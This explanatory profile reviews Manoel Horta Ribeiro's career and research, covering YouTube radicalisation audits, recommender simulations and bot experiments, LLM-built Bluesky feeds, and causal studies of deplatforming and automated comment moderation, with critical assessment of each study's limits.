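# Manoel Horta Ribeiro: career and research, from UFMG and EPFL to Princeton

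## Who is Manoel Horta Ribeiro, and how did he get from UFMG to Princeton?

Manoel Horta Ribeiro is a Brazilian computer scientist and an assistant professor at Princeton University. He studies how online platforms recommend and moderate content, and how large language models (LLMs) affect people and platforms. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and can write and converse. His field is computational social science, the study of social behaviour using large digital datasets, online experiments and computational methods.

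Much of his work concerns content moderation and recommender systems. Content moderation is how a platform or its volunteers deal with posts and users that break rules, for example by deleting posts, reviewing them before publication, issuing warnings or banning users. A recommender system is the algorithm that chooses which items a platform shows a user next, such as the next video on YouTube. Outsiders find both hard to study because the companies own the records. Schwarz (2025), in *Manoel Horta Ribeiro, expert in social computing, joins the faculty*, quotes him as saying, "It's not like we have a census bureau that will hand you the data." So he often scrapes data from websites, and he has sometimes worked inside the companies.

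### Degrees and posts

According to his CV, Horta Ribeiro did his bachelor's degree in computer science from 2013 to 2017 and his master's from 2017 to 2019, both at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte. Wagner Meira Jr and Virgílio Almeida advised his master's, and a Google Latin America Research Award supported him from 2018. In 2019 he moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, for a doctorate under Robert West in the Data Science Lab. He finished in 2024, and EPFL gave his thesis a distinction.

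He was a research intern at Facebook under Justin Cheng in 2021, then a contractor for the company, by then renamed Meta, until 2022. In 2023 he worked as a contractor for Reddit under Sanjay Kairam and as an intern at Microsoft Research under Siddharth Suri and Teny Shapiro. He later published on content moderation with both Cheng and Kairam. Facebook also gave him an $84,000 fellowship in computational social science for 2021–2022. On the Facebook Research page for fellows, he described his doctorate as an effort to "characterize troublesome online phenomena" and to learn how moderation policies and recommendation algorithms could help.

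He started at Princeton on 16 January 2025, according to the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). His post is in the computer science department. He is also affiliated with CITP and sits on its steering committee.

### The case for studying users

In his master's dissertation, *Misinformation, radicalization and hate through the lens of users* (2019), Horta Ribeiro argues that researchers who want to understand hate speech or fake news should study users rather than single posts. The same words can be hateful in a politician's speech and harmless in a rap lyric, and two people who know the context may still disagree about them. A user's record supplies some of the missing context, such as political orientation, habits and connections. The case for studying users is stronger for radicalisation, because it is a change in a person over time and no single post can show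 it.

The argument rests on three case studies. In the earliest, *Everything I Disagree With is #FakeNews* (2017), Horta Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues asked whether Twitter users apply the label "fake news" to whatever they dislike. They collected 833,962 tweets from May 2017 that shared links somebody had tagged with terms such as #fakenews, whether or not the tweets themselves used the tag. They used a second collection, of 246 million tweets about US politics, to estimate how far each user leaned towards Republicans or Democrats. Starting from the official profiles of politicians and parties, they measured how close each user was to them in the retweet network.

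Users around the "fake news" links were more polarised than users who tweeted about politics in general, and each camp cited outlets on its own side to call the other side's news fake. This is a problem for any platform that hopes to find false stories by letting users vote. The evidence is correlational, though, and the team could estimate a political leaning for only 29% of the users in the "fake news" collection. The team suggests that the topic itself raises polarisation, but the comparison would look the same if strong partisans were simply more likely to join such arguments.

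The second case study is the most substantial. Horta Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, set out to find hateful accounts without relying on a list of slurs, because such a list misses people who use code words or sarcasm. The team proceeded as follows:

1. A crawler moved through Twitter from retweet to retweet and gathered 100,386 users, 2,286,592 retweet links between them, and up to 200 tweets from each user.
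2. The team marked every user who had written any of 23 terms that occur mostly in hate speech, such as "white genocide". These users got a score of 1 and all others a score of 0.
3. Each user's score then became the average of their own score and the scores of the people they had retweeted. The team ran this step twice. With endless repetition everybody would end up with the same score.
4. The team divided the users into four bands by score and drew up to 1,500 at random from each. The sample therefore included people who never used the terms but retweeted those who did.
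5. Crowd workers looked at whole profiles and judged whether the account endorsed content that humiliates or insults a group, or supports the narratives of hate groups. Three workers judged each profile, and up to five if they disagreed.

The workers labelled 4,972 users and found 544 of them hateful. By mid-January 2018, Twitter had suspended 96 of the 544 (about 18%), compared with 40 of the 4,427 normal users (under 1%), which lends the labels some support.

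The hateful users tweeted more often than normal users, and the median hateful user was more central in the retweet network, contrary to the stereotype of the lone wolf. They also used fewer words about hate, anger and terrorism and more words about love, which is a problem for the many studies that collect hate speech by searching for hateful words.

About 41% of their retweets went to other hateful users, 71 times the proportion expected from their share of the network. That multiple is probably too high. The sampling favoured people close to users of the 23 terms, which built in some of the clustering, and the expected proportion appears to count only the hateful users whom crowd workers found in the 5% of the network they checked. Suspended accounts are a better check because nobody selected them for their position in the network. They were still about 11 times likelier than chance to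 retweet each other.

To see whether this clustering helps detection, the team compared standard classifiers, which used only a user's own words and activity, with GraphSAGE, an algorithm that also uses the features of the user's neighbours in the network. GraphSAGE ranked a random hateful user above a random normal one 95% of the time, a measure known as AUC, compared with 88% for the best standard classifier. The gap was wider on the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged users who are really hateful with the share of hateful users the model catches. GraphSAGE scored 67 and the standard classifier 52. Adding data on activity and network position to the standard classifier changed almost nothing, so the gain seems to come from the neighbours' features. GraphSAGE also did better at predicting which accounts Twitter would suspend, with an AUC of 93% against 89%. Accuracy is the least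 useful measure here, because a model that called everybody normal would have scored 89%, close to GraphSAGE's 91%.

A model with an F1 of 67 still misclassifies many users, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues propose using it as a first filter before human review. They also worry that a platform could suspend people for their context and not for anything they wrote. The result supports the dissertation's larger claim less than it appears to, because the experiment compared two ways of classifying users and did not test whether classifying users works better than classifying posts. The researchers also concede that they cannot tell how much of the hateful content comes from how many people.

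The third case study traced the movement of YouTube commenters towards far-right channels and grew into his best-known paper. Altmetric, which counts mentions of research in the news and on social media, ranked that paper among the 100 most discussed of 2019. The dissertation took third place in the Brazilian Computing Society's 2020 contest, for which Horta Ribeiro, Almeida and Meira wrote a short version under the same title.

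### Electrocardiograms

Horta Ribeiro also worked on a medical project at UFMG. In *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, Ribeiro, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to recognise six abnormalities in the standard electrocardiogram, a short recording of the heart's electrical activity made with electrodes on the chest and limbs. The data came from a public telehealth service in the state of Minas Gerais, where cardiologists read recordings from local clinics. The collection held 2,322,513 recordings from about 1.7 million patients. Horta Ribeiro helped to design the study, prepare and label the data, and build and tune the network. Antônio Ribeiro was the first author, and *Nature Communications* published the paper in 2020.

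On 827 test recordings, the network equalled or beat cardiology residents, emergency residents and medical students on the F1 score for all six abnormalities. According to the abstract, it outperforms the cardiology residents, but the paper's statistical tests showed no significant difference for most of the abnormalities. Some conditions were rare in the test set (13 recordings showed atrial fibrillation), so a few mistakes could change a score substantially. It is safer to describe the network as "at least as good as" residents and students, as the paper's conclusion does.

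### The first paper with Robert West

Horta Ribeiro was an intern at EPFL before he started his doctorate. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) lists his affiliation as UFMG, with a note that he did the work during the internship. The paper reports an experiment on what happens when people rewrite a message as they pass it along. Earlier research on how information spreads online had mostly treated messages as fixed.

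The experiment used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. One crowd worker cut an abstract of about 2,000 characters to 1,000. Another, who saw only that summary, cut it to 500, and others continued the same way to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters. Each abstract went through eight such chains. For comparison, other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original. Both sets lose detail because they are short, so any extra error in the chains must come from summarizing summaries. The researchers call this extra error the telephone effect, after the children's game.

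Chain summaries were worse than direct summaries, especially at preserving the most important part, the study's conclusion. At a given length, they were about 25 percentage points less likely to state it correctly. Minor facts about the participants survived better. In one chain, about coffee and mortality, the original reported that coffee drinkers died more often, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The last summary contradicted the original, which could happen without anyone in the chain intending to mislead.

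However, when workers summarized the best summary from the previous group, the new summary often kept the facts as well as a direct summary did, or better, presumably because 500 characters of plain text are easier to understand than 2,000 characters of technical text. Even then, the conclusion was preserved less well than in direct summaries. Knowing the topic helped workers keep more facts when they summarized the original, but the study found no significant benefit in the chains.

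Participants had to rewrite messages in their own words, with copy and paste disabled, whereas a retweet passes a message on intact. The experiment therefore measures how much rewriting damages a message, but not how often people rewrite.

### Collaborators

West became by far his most frequent co-author, appearing on more than 20 of the 29 selected publications in Horta Ribeiro's early 2025 CV. The table lists the main collaborators by place and period.

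| Place and period | Main collaborators | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| UFMG, to 2019 | Wagner Meira Jr, Virgílio Almeida, Pedro Calais, Raphael Ottoni | Misinformation and hate on Twitter; far-right channels on YouTube |
| UFMG and its telehealth centre, to 2021 | Antônio Ribeiro, Antonio Luiz Ribeiro | Electrocardiograms |
| EPFL, 2019–2024 | Robert West, Kristina Gligorić, Giuseppe Russo, Veniamin Veselovsky, Francesco Salvi | Message distortion, moderation, recommendation, LLMs |
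| Other universities, from 2021 | Savvas Zannettou, Jeremy Blackburn, Shagun Jhaver | Communities that platforms banned |
| Other universities, from 2023 | Homa Hosseinmardi, Duncan Watts | YouTube's recommendations; the shutdown of Parler |
| Facebook/Meta, 2021–2022 | Justin Cheng | Moderation of Facebook groups and comments |
| Reddit, 2023 | Sanjay Kairam | Guidance for people writing posts |
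| Microsoft Research, 2023 | Siddharth Suri, Teny Shapiro | Social media inside companies |
| Princeton, from 2025 | Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, Andrés Monroy-Hernández, Aleksandra Korolova | Feeds that users build themselves; joint supervision |

### The Princeton group

At Princeton he leads the Humans and Machines Lab, which combines computational social science with artificial intelligence and the study of how people use computers. Its first cohort of postdocs and students joined in October 2025. The lab lists two postdocs, five doctoral students and three master's students as members, as well as visitors.

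Some of them followed him from Lausanne. Salvi, now a doctoral student in the group, wrote a master's thesis under him at EPFL and is the first author of their experiment on how well an LLM persuades people in debate. Omar El Malki came from EPFL as a visiting student in the summer of 2025. Schwarz (2026), in *What happens when social media users take back control?*, names El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré, Monroy-Hernández and Horta Ribeiro as the researchers behind a tool that lets people build their own social media feeds from scratch. Veselovsky also went from EPFL to Princeton for a doctorate. Horta Ribeiro's page for prospective students, *Let's work together!*, lists 21 people whom he advised during his EPFL years.

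His first Princeton course, in spring 2025, was a graduate seminar called *Machine Behavior*. Students examined how machine learning models behave, much as social scientists study people, and whether models could simulate human behaviour. They read contrasting papers, such as a proposal to use language models in place of survey respondents, followed two days later by an argument that models should not replace human participants because they misrepresent identity groups and understate the differences within them. In another class, they compared two audits of YouTube's recommender system, one of which he had co-written. A team research project made up 60% of the grade. In spring 2026 he added a course on empirical methods for computer scientists, covering how to establish cause and effect and how to evaluate systems and models.

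## What has he found about recommendation algorithms?

In his best-known paper, Horta Ribeiro asked whether people on YouTube move from mild political videos to extreme ones, and whether the site's recommendations push them there. Many people already believed this, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had argued in 2018 that YouTube promoted ever more extreme videos to keep people watching, but most of the evidence was anecdotal. Horta Ribeiro's later work suggests instead that, since at least 2019, heavy viewers of partisan videos have chosen more of them than the algorithm would serve.

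### Commenters who moved to the far right

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues sorted 349 channels into four groups for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). Horta Ribeiro did most of the work at UFMG, with co-authors there and at EPFL, and presented the paper at a conference in 2020.

| Group | What the channels have in common | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Dark Web (I.D.W.) | Academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views | 85 |
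| Alt-lite | Activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with the same ideas | 112 |
| Alt-right | Open supporters of ideas such as a white ethnostate | 84 |
| Media | News outlets and magazines, for comparison | 68 |

The borders between the categories are blurry. Two of the researchers labelled most of the political channels, agreed on about 76% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They used the Alt-right label only for the most extreme cases. The channels held 330,925 videos, with 72 million comments from about 6 million users.

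Outsiders cannot see who watches what, so the team used comments as evidence of viewing. They checked whether people who had commented only on I.D.W. or Alt-lite videos in a given period commented on Alt-right videos in later years, and compared them with people who had commented only on media channels.

About 12% of the I.D.W. and Alt-lite commenters from 2017, more than 60,000 people, commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, compared with roughly 5% of the media commenters. The starting group had 1.25 million people, so the 12% seems to count only those whom the team could still find commenting a year later. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on I.D.W. or Alt-lite videos. Most of them came from the Alt-lite. People who had commented only on I.D.W. channels behaved more like the media audience, which weakens the popular idea that podcasts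 like Rogan's are the main route to the Alt-right.

The evidence on recommendations is much weaker. Between May and July 2019, the team collected about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations, the "related channels" that YouTube listed on a channel's page. They then simulated a viewer who clicks through five recommendations at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 tries by following channel recommendations and about once in 2,000 by following video recommendations. Even the video figure overstates the chance, because the simulation ignored recommendations that led outside the sample, which made up more than three quarters of the total.

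### The critics

People who comment on videos are probably more committed than those who only watch, so the migration rates may not hold for the whole audience. The researchers read 900 random comments from the three political groups and found only five that criticised the video, which suggests that the commenters were sympathetic but not that they were representative of all viewers.

The team's crawler never logged in, so YouTube made its recommendations without a viewing history, and real users may have seen something quite different. The crawler also recorded only a few months of 2019, while the commenters had been changing channels for years before that. Even perfect data on both recommendations and commenters wouldn't show whether the recommendations caused the moves, since people can change channels for many reasons.

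In *Right-Wing YouTube*, the political scientists Munger and Phillips (2022) offered another reason. In their "supply and demand" account, an audience for far-right video already existed, and YouTube made videos for that audience cheap to produce. They found that far-right viewing peaked in 2017, well before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such videos. They accepted the overlap between commenters as "compelling evidence" but objected to the phrase "radicalization pipeline", which they called a narrative from journalism.

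Horta Ribeiro had already answered an early draft in a 2019 blog post, *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*. He conceded that his own paper "fails to demonstrate" a noteworthy effect of the algorithm, and complained that the press kept treating it as a study of the algorithm. He added that failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. He also suspected that far-right viewing had fallen partly because YouTube had banned some of the biggest channels, including three of the top five in his Alt-right sample.

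His main reply was that supply and demand cannot explain why people would start with milder channels and then move if the audience had been there all along. His own data make this argument less decisive, because Alt-right channels had published only a little over 20% of their videos before 2016, compared with nearly 40% for the Alt-lite. Someone with far-right tastes in 2014 had less to choose from and could have watched Alt-lite channels until something closer to their tastes appeared, which would look the same as migration in the comments.

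Other researchers found that YouTube's algorithm favoured mainstream content. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, summarises a 2019 study by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, who concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white identitarian and conspiracy channels. Such findings have hardly changed the reputation of Horta Ribeiro's audit. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) still cites it for showing how recommendations could lead users towards extremist content, which is the audit's weakest part.

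### The amplification paradox

By 2022, studies of YouTube's recommendations seemed to contradict each other. Some teams ran bots that watched a few videos and then clicked on whatever YouTube suggested, and the bots drifted towards more partisan or false content. Teams that studied real people's browsing found that recommendations played little part in leading them to such content. For example, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that the audience for extremist channels was mostly people high in racial and gender resentment who sought the videos out (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, 2022).

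*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small simulation to show how both results could be true. The simulation has 600 users, spread from left to right, and 600 items in five topics from Far Left to Far Right. Each item has a "utility" for each user, which is how much that user wants it. The extreme topics are niche, so a few users value them highly and most value them hardly at all.

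The simulated recommender uses no information about politics. For each user, it finds the ten others with the most similar histories, scores items by how many of those ten have consumed them (closer matches count for more), and offers 20 items at a time. Once the system has collected user histories, the researchers add a new user with a single item in their history, who chooses in one of two ways.

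- **Blind choice.** The user picks at random from whatever the recommender offers, like the bots in an audit. Wherever users start, they see more and more of the extreme topics. For those who start with a Far Right item, that topic grows from about 13% of recommendations to about 17% after 20 steps. Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the drift is real but modest.
- **Choice by preference.** The user is more likely to pick items with higher utility. Users who start in the centre now rarely see extreme items and rarely choose them.

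The researchers say the recommender "amplifies" a topic if a user consumes more of it than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue according to taste. If Left items would make up 25% of what someone consumes based on taste alone, but actually make up 50%, the system has amplified them. By this measure, it never amplified the extreme topics when users followed their preferences. Audits using bots that click without regard to preferences can therefore find a drift that hardly any real person experiences. Horta Ribeiro's own 2019 simulation, which used random clicks, is open to the same criticism.

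The team tried only one set of parameters and compared the result to an "existence proof". A simple model can produce both findings, but this does not mean that YouTube works this way. A bigger limitation is that the simulated users' tastes never change. Radicalisation is a change in what people want, so the simulation rules out by assumption what critics of YouTube worry about. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that later models should let the recommender shape preferences.

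### Counterfactual bots

The next step was to compare blind clicking with real choices on YouTube itself. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, with Horta Ribeiro among the co-authors, ran the experiment as follows:

1. The team started with the browsing records of 87,988 US desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022, which came from the market research company Nielsen. They took stretches of 120 YouTube videos and selected 125 of them, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from far-right viewers. The far-right type made up only about 1% of all the stretches, so the team deliberately oversampled it.
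2. For each stretch, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. YouTube now had the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the 60 videos that the real person had watched next.
4. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's first 30, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
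5. The team gave each video a score for the political leaning of its channel, and subtracted the score of each recommendation-following bot from the control's. A positive gap means that the person watched videos further to the right than YouTube would have served.

Over 1,304 runs, the baseline gap was positive for all three rules, at 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. The standard deviation between videos on this scale is 0.08. The gap also grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for every far-right video among the first 60, so 20 such videos would widen it by roughly half a standard deviation or more. The bots that followed recommendations drifted towards the centre, and drifted furthest when they had copied the most extreme viewers. The team found a similar pattern for far-left viewers.

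In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist would watch. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, whether the bot had previously watched 30 partisan videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos.

Brown reports that Horta Ribeiro wrote on X, "If you randomly follow the algorithm, you probably would consume less radical content." This is a fair summary for heavy partisan viewers, but following the algorithm made little difference for centrists, who accounted for about two thirds of the histories.

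The control bot copied a real person who was using YouTube with recommendations switched on, and who presumably clicked on some of them. The experiment therefore compares following the recommender with choosing for oneself, rather than YouTube with a version that has no recommender, which Horta Ribeiro calls "ill-defined" in his *Research Statement*. The experiment also can't show whether years of earlier recommendations helped form the tastes that the bots copied. In the same statement, he writes that the recommender "drives people away from extreme content", which is a stronger claim than the design supports.

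The study covers only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of activity into two or three days. It also does not cover YouTube before 2019. The company claimed that its changes that year cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old system.

The 2020 paper's finding on the movement of commenters still stands, because the bots never tested it. Its suggestion that personalisation might strengthen the pull towards fringe channels is now weaker, because the bots received personalised recommendations and drifted the other way, at least on the sidebar and homepage of 2023. They did not test channel recommendations, the only route by which the audit had regularly reached the Alt-right. The algorithm of 2016 may still have done what its critics said. Even a moderate recommender leaves the videos online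 for people who look for them, which is why Tech Policy Press titled its reply to this line of research *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem*.

### Bonsai: feeds that users write themselves

At Princeton, Horta Ribeiro has moved from auditing feeds to building them. In a 2025 *Meet the Researcher* interview with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he said that AI-generated videos sometimes feel like "the lowest value content", but that AI might also help align feeds with "the content we actually want to consume".

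El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, put this idea into practice on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for it. Most platforms infer what people want from what they click on. With Bonsai, users describe the feed they want in ordinary words, and the system builds it in four stages:

1. **Planning.** An LLM, GPT-4o, turns the description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
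2. **Sourcing.** The system collects up to 100 posts from each source over the past four days, then looks for new ones every 30 minutes.
3. **Curating.** GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's wishes and drops the zeros.
4. **Ranking.** The system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and the user chooses which of these matters most.

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried it for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025, with an interview before and after. They built 36 feeds, of which 20 combined several topics and 15 had instructions to filter something out. One man wanted his usual timeline "without any US mention". When seven annotators checked posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions, they rated 70% as relevant and said 7% should have been excluded.

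Several participants were relieved that a "like" no longer changed what they would see next. One wanted to see less of a particular political conflict but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. Participants complained most about the effort. Four people kept refining their feeds and thought it worthwhile, while five made a few edits and stopped. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy". On the same problem, Schwarz quotes Horta Ribeiro as wanting to know what happens when users have to deal with "this agency, with its messiness".

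The study had no comparison group, and Bluesky's own algorithmic feed is a weak baseline. El Malki and colleagues present Bonsai as a pilot, since running a large model on every post would cost too much for a big platform. A few participants also worried about echo chambers, and the bot experiment partly supports that worry. If partisan viewers already choose more extreme videos than YouTube would recommend, a feed that follows their instructions could show them even more extreme content. Bonsai's users mostly wrote filters to reduce outrage and politics, but they were fifteen volunteers, nearly all academics, and not the people the YouTube studies were about.

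## What did his doctoral research show about content moderation?

In his doctoral thesis, *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, Horta Ribeiro (2024) studies the causal effects of moderation. People whose comments Facebook deletes probably break more rules than other users both before and after the deletion, so simply comparing the two groups would make deletion look harmful. A randomised experiment would solve this problem, but it would require the platform to leave up threats it had already detected.

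Five of the thesis's six studies use records of actions that platforms and moderators took independently of the research. Some of these are natural experiments, in which outside circumstances assign a treatment in a way that lets researchers estimate its effect. The sixth study is a randomised experiment on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro chose to study moderation partly because the date of a ban is public, whereas YouTube can change its recommender over a year without telling anyone.

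Horta Ribeiro defended the thesis on 28 June 2024. Karl Aberer presided over the jury, and the examiners were Jake Hofman, Arvind Narayanan and Daniel Gatica-Perez.

### Communities that built their own websites

Deplatforming means removing a person, a community or a whole website from the service that hosts it. One worry is that the people affected will move somewhere with looser rules and become more extreme there. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues followed two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Members of r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", blamed their looks for their loneliness, and Reddit banned the community in November 2017. The team collected posts from the 120 days before and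 the 120 days after each move.

| | r/The_Donald, then thedonald.win | r/Incels, then incels.co |
|---|---|---|
| People posting, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments, before | 2,954,705 | 358,053 |
| Posts and comments, after | 2,670,797 | 410,903 |

To estimate the effect of the move, the team fitted one trend line to the days before it and another to the days after, and measured the gap between them. The number of newcomers fell by about 78 a day for The_Donald, or 30% of the earlier average. For Incels it fell by about 215 a day, which is more than the earlier average because the subreddit had been growing fast. Daily posts fell by 55% of the earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels.

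The evidence that the communities lost users is stronger than the evidence that they lost posts. Over the full 120 days, thedonald.win had only about 10% fewer posts than its subreddit had, and incels.co had about 15% more than its own. Posting on thedonald.win climbed again, especially after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and the estimated drop for Incels is relative to a rising trend.

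The remaining users also posted more on average, which could mean that the ban had motivated people to post more. To check, the team looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, and matched 8,651 people from The_Donald and 286 from Incels. After the move, a typical matched user from The_Donald posted about 40% less, and one from Incels about 30% less. The matched users had been unusually active on Reddit, so the average rose because casual members didn't move.

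The team measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google model that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is. They looked at posts mentioning each community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or women. On thedonald.win, the toxic share of these posts jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average, then fell by about 0.006 points a day, which removed most of the increase within the 120 days. The Incels community showed no significant change. Among matched users from The_Donald with at least one toxic post on each site, toxicity rose by about 32%, so the departure of milder members cannot explain the whole increase.

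*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* therefore describes a trade-off, and Horta Ribeiro concedes that he cannot say whether half as many posts with 10% more toxicity would be an improvement. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports a similar drop in activity among members of two other banned subreddits, GreatAwakening and FatPeopleHate, who moved to the site Voat. Horta Ribeiro advises banning such communities early, before they have enough members to sustain a website. This is plausible, but a study of two communities could not compare early bans with late ones.

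### Parler

Members of a banned community may also scatter across many sites, where a study of one new website would miss them. For *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) therefore tracked people across the web. Parler was a fringe platform, a site with looser rules that attracts users and communities banned elsewhere. It had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it returned on another host on 25 February.

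The data came from two Nielsen panels of people paid to let the company track their devices, one with 76,677 desktop users and the other with 36,028 mobile users. Unlike studies of posts, the panels included people who only read. In the panel data, total activity on fringe platforms rose while Parler was offline. But the Capitol attack alone could have caused that rise, so the team used a method called difference-in-differences.

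The method compares how two groups changed. One group had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The other had spent more than three minutes on other fringe platforms, such as Gab or Rumble, but less than three on Parler. The team matched the groups on demographics and earlier activity, which left 400 desktop users and 596 mobile users. The effect, δ, is:

δ = (Parler group after − Parler group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

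As an invented example, suppose the chance that a Parler user visits some other fringe platform on a given day rises from 20% to 35%, while the comparison group's chance rises from 30% to 33%. The comparison group's 3-point rise serves as an estimate of how much the Capitol attack and everything else would have raised Parler users' chance without the shutdown. Subtracting it from the Parler users' 15-point rise gives an estimated shutdown effect of 12 points.

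The team estimated δ with a regression:

Yᵢₜ = γPₜ + λTᵢ + δPₜTᵢ + εᵢₜ

Y is the activity of user i on day t. P is 1 after the shutdown and 0 before it, and T is 1 for Parler users and 0 for the comparison group. γ is the change over time that both groups share, λ is the constant difference between them, and ε is the remainder. The δ term is nonzero only for Parler users after the shutdown.

| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
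|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users went elsewhere, and the shutdown did not measurably reduce their use of fringe platforms overall. But each comparison included only a few hundred people, so the study could have missed a modest increase or decrease.

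The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown. Their parallel trends beforehand support this assumption. But large platforms banned Trump shortly after the attack, and if that drove Parler's users to fringe sites more than it drove the comparison group, the estimate would attribute the difference to the shutdown. Users arriving from Parler may also have made Gab and Rumble livelier and so increased the comparison group's activity there, which would make the estimated move to those sites too small.

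Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once, or acting before a crisis. Their data contain no example of either.

### Banned influencers

Bans on individuals seem to work better. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) studied 165 bans of 101 people between 2016 and 2021, including the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. They measured attention by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which do not depend on any one social network. They again used difference-in-differences, comparing banned people with people banned later.

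Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the person were 63% lower (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) than they would otherwise have been. Wikipedia views were 43% lower (24% to 57%). The drop was larger for people who had been well known a year earlier and for those banned over misinformation.

Most bans follow a scandal, which also affects attention. The team argues that a scandal can only raise interest, so the true effect of the ban must be at least as large as the estimate. This is reasonable for the first weeks but less so after a year. A scandal can also cost someone a job or allies, and the estimated effect of the ban would then include attention lost because of the scandal.

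The team's main policy advice is to consider temporary bans, because they found no significant difference between the effects of temporary and permanent bans. The evidence is weak. On Google, the interval for the difference runs from −45% to +135%, so the two kinds of ban could have quite different effects.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture that the result is compatible with the one on Parler because the audiences differ. People on Parler had chosen to be there and would look for a replacement, while many people who saw Jones on Twitter had come across him by chance and would not follow him to another site. This conjecture fits the YouTube studies, in which heavy viewers of partisan videos sought them out. The two studies also measured different things. Searches for Jones could fall even if his core audience stayed, because a devoted fan who has bookmarked his website no longer needs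 to search for him.

After a ban, attention may also move to similar people. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that deplatforming on Twitter was associated with a larger share of content from other right-wing influencers and commentators, and with wider spread of their tweets. This does not show that deplatforming caused these changes, but a study that tracked only the banned person would miss them.

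### Deleted comments on Facebook

Most moderation applies to individual posts and comments. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) asked whether people behave better after Facebook's software deletes a comment. They analyzed 412 million comments by adult US users from June to August 2022.

A classifier gives every comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment unless a reader chooses to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. Facebook is much more likely to delete comments just above the higher threshold than those just below it, even though the two groups are nearly the same. A regression discontinuity design compares these groups to approximate an experiment.

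The threshold does not settle everything, since users may report a comment below it and other systems may protect one above it. The design is therefore "fuzzy", and the effect is a ratio of two jumps at the threshold t:

effect = (Y just above t − Y just below t) ÷ (X just above t − X just below t)

Y is the average outcome, such as later violations per user, and X is the share of comments deleted. In another invented example, Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% just above it, and the commenters later commit an average of 0.25 and 0.20 violations, respectively. Deleting an extra 50 percentage points of comments reduces violations by 0.05 per user, so each deletion prevents 0.1 violations on average.

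The real effects on people with no recent violations were substantial:

- **Rule-breaking.** In the week after a deletion, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. Over 28 days the reduction was 0.19.
- **Engagement.** They wrote 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13. Over 28 days the estimated loss was 2 comments and no longer significant.

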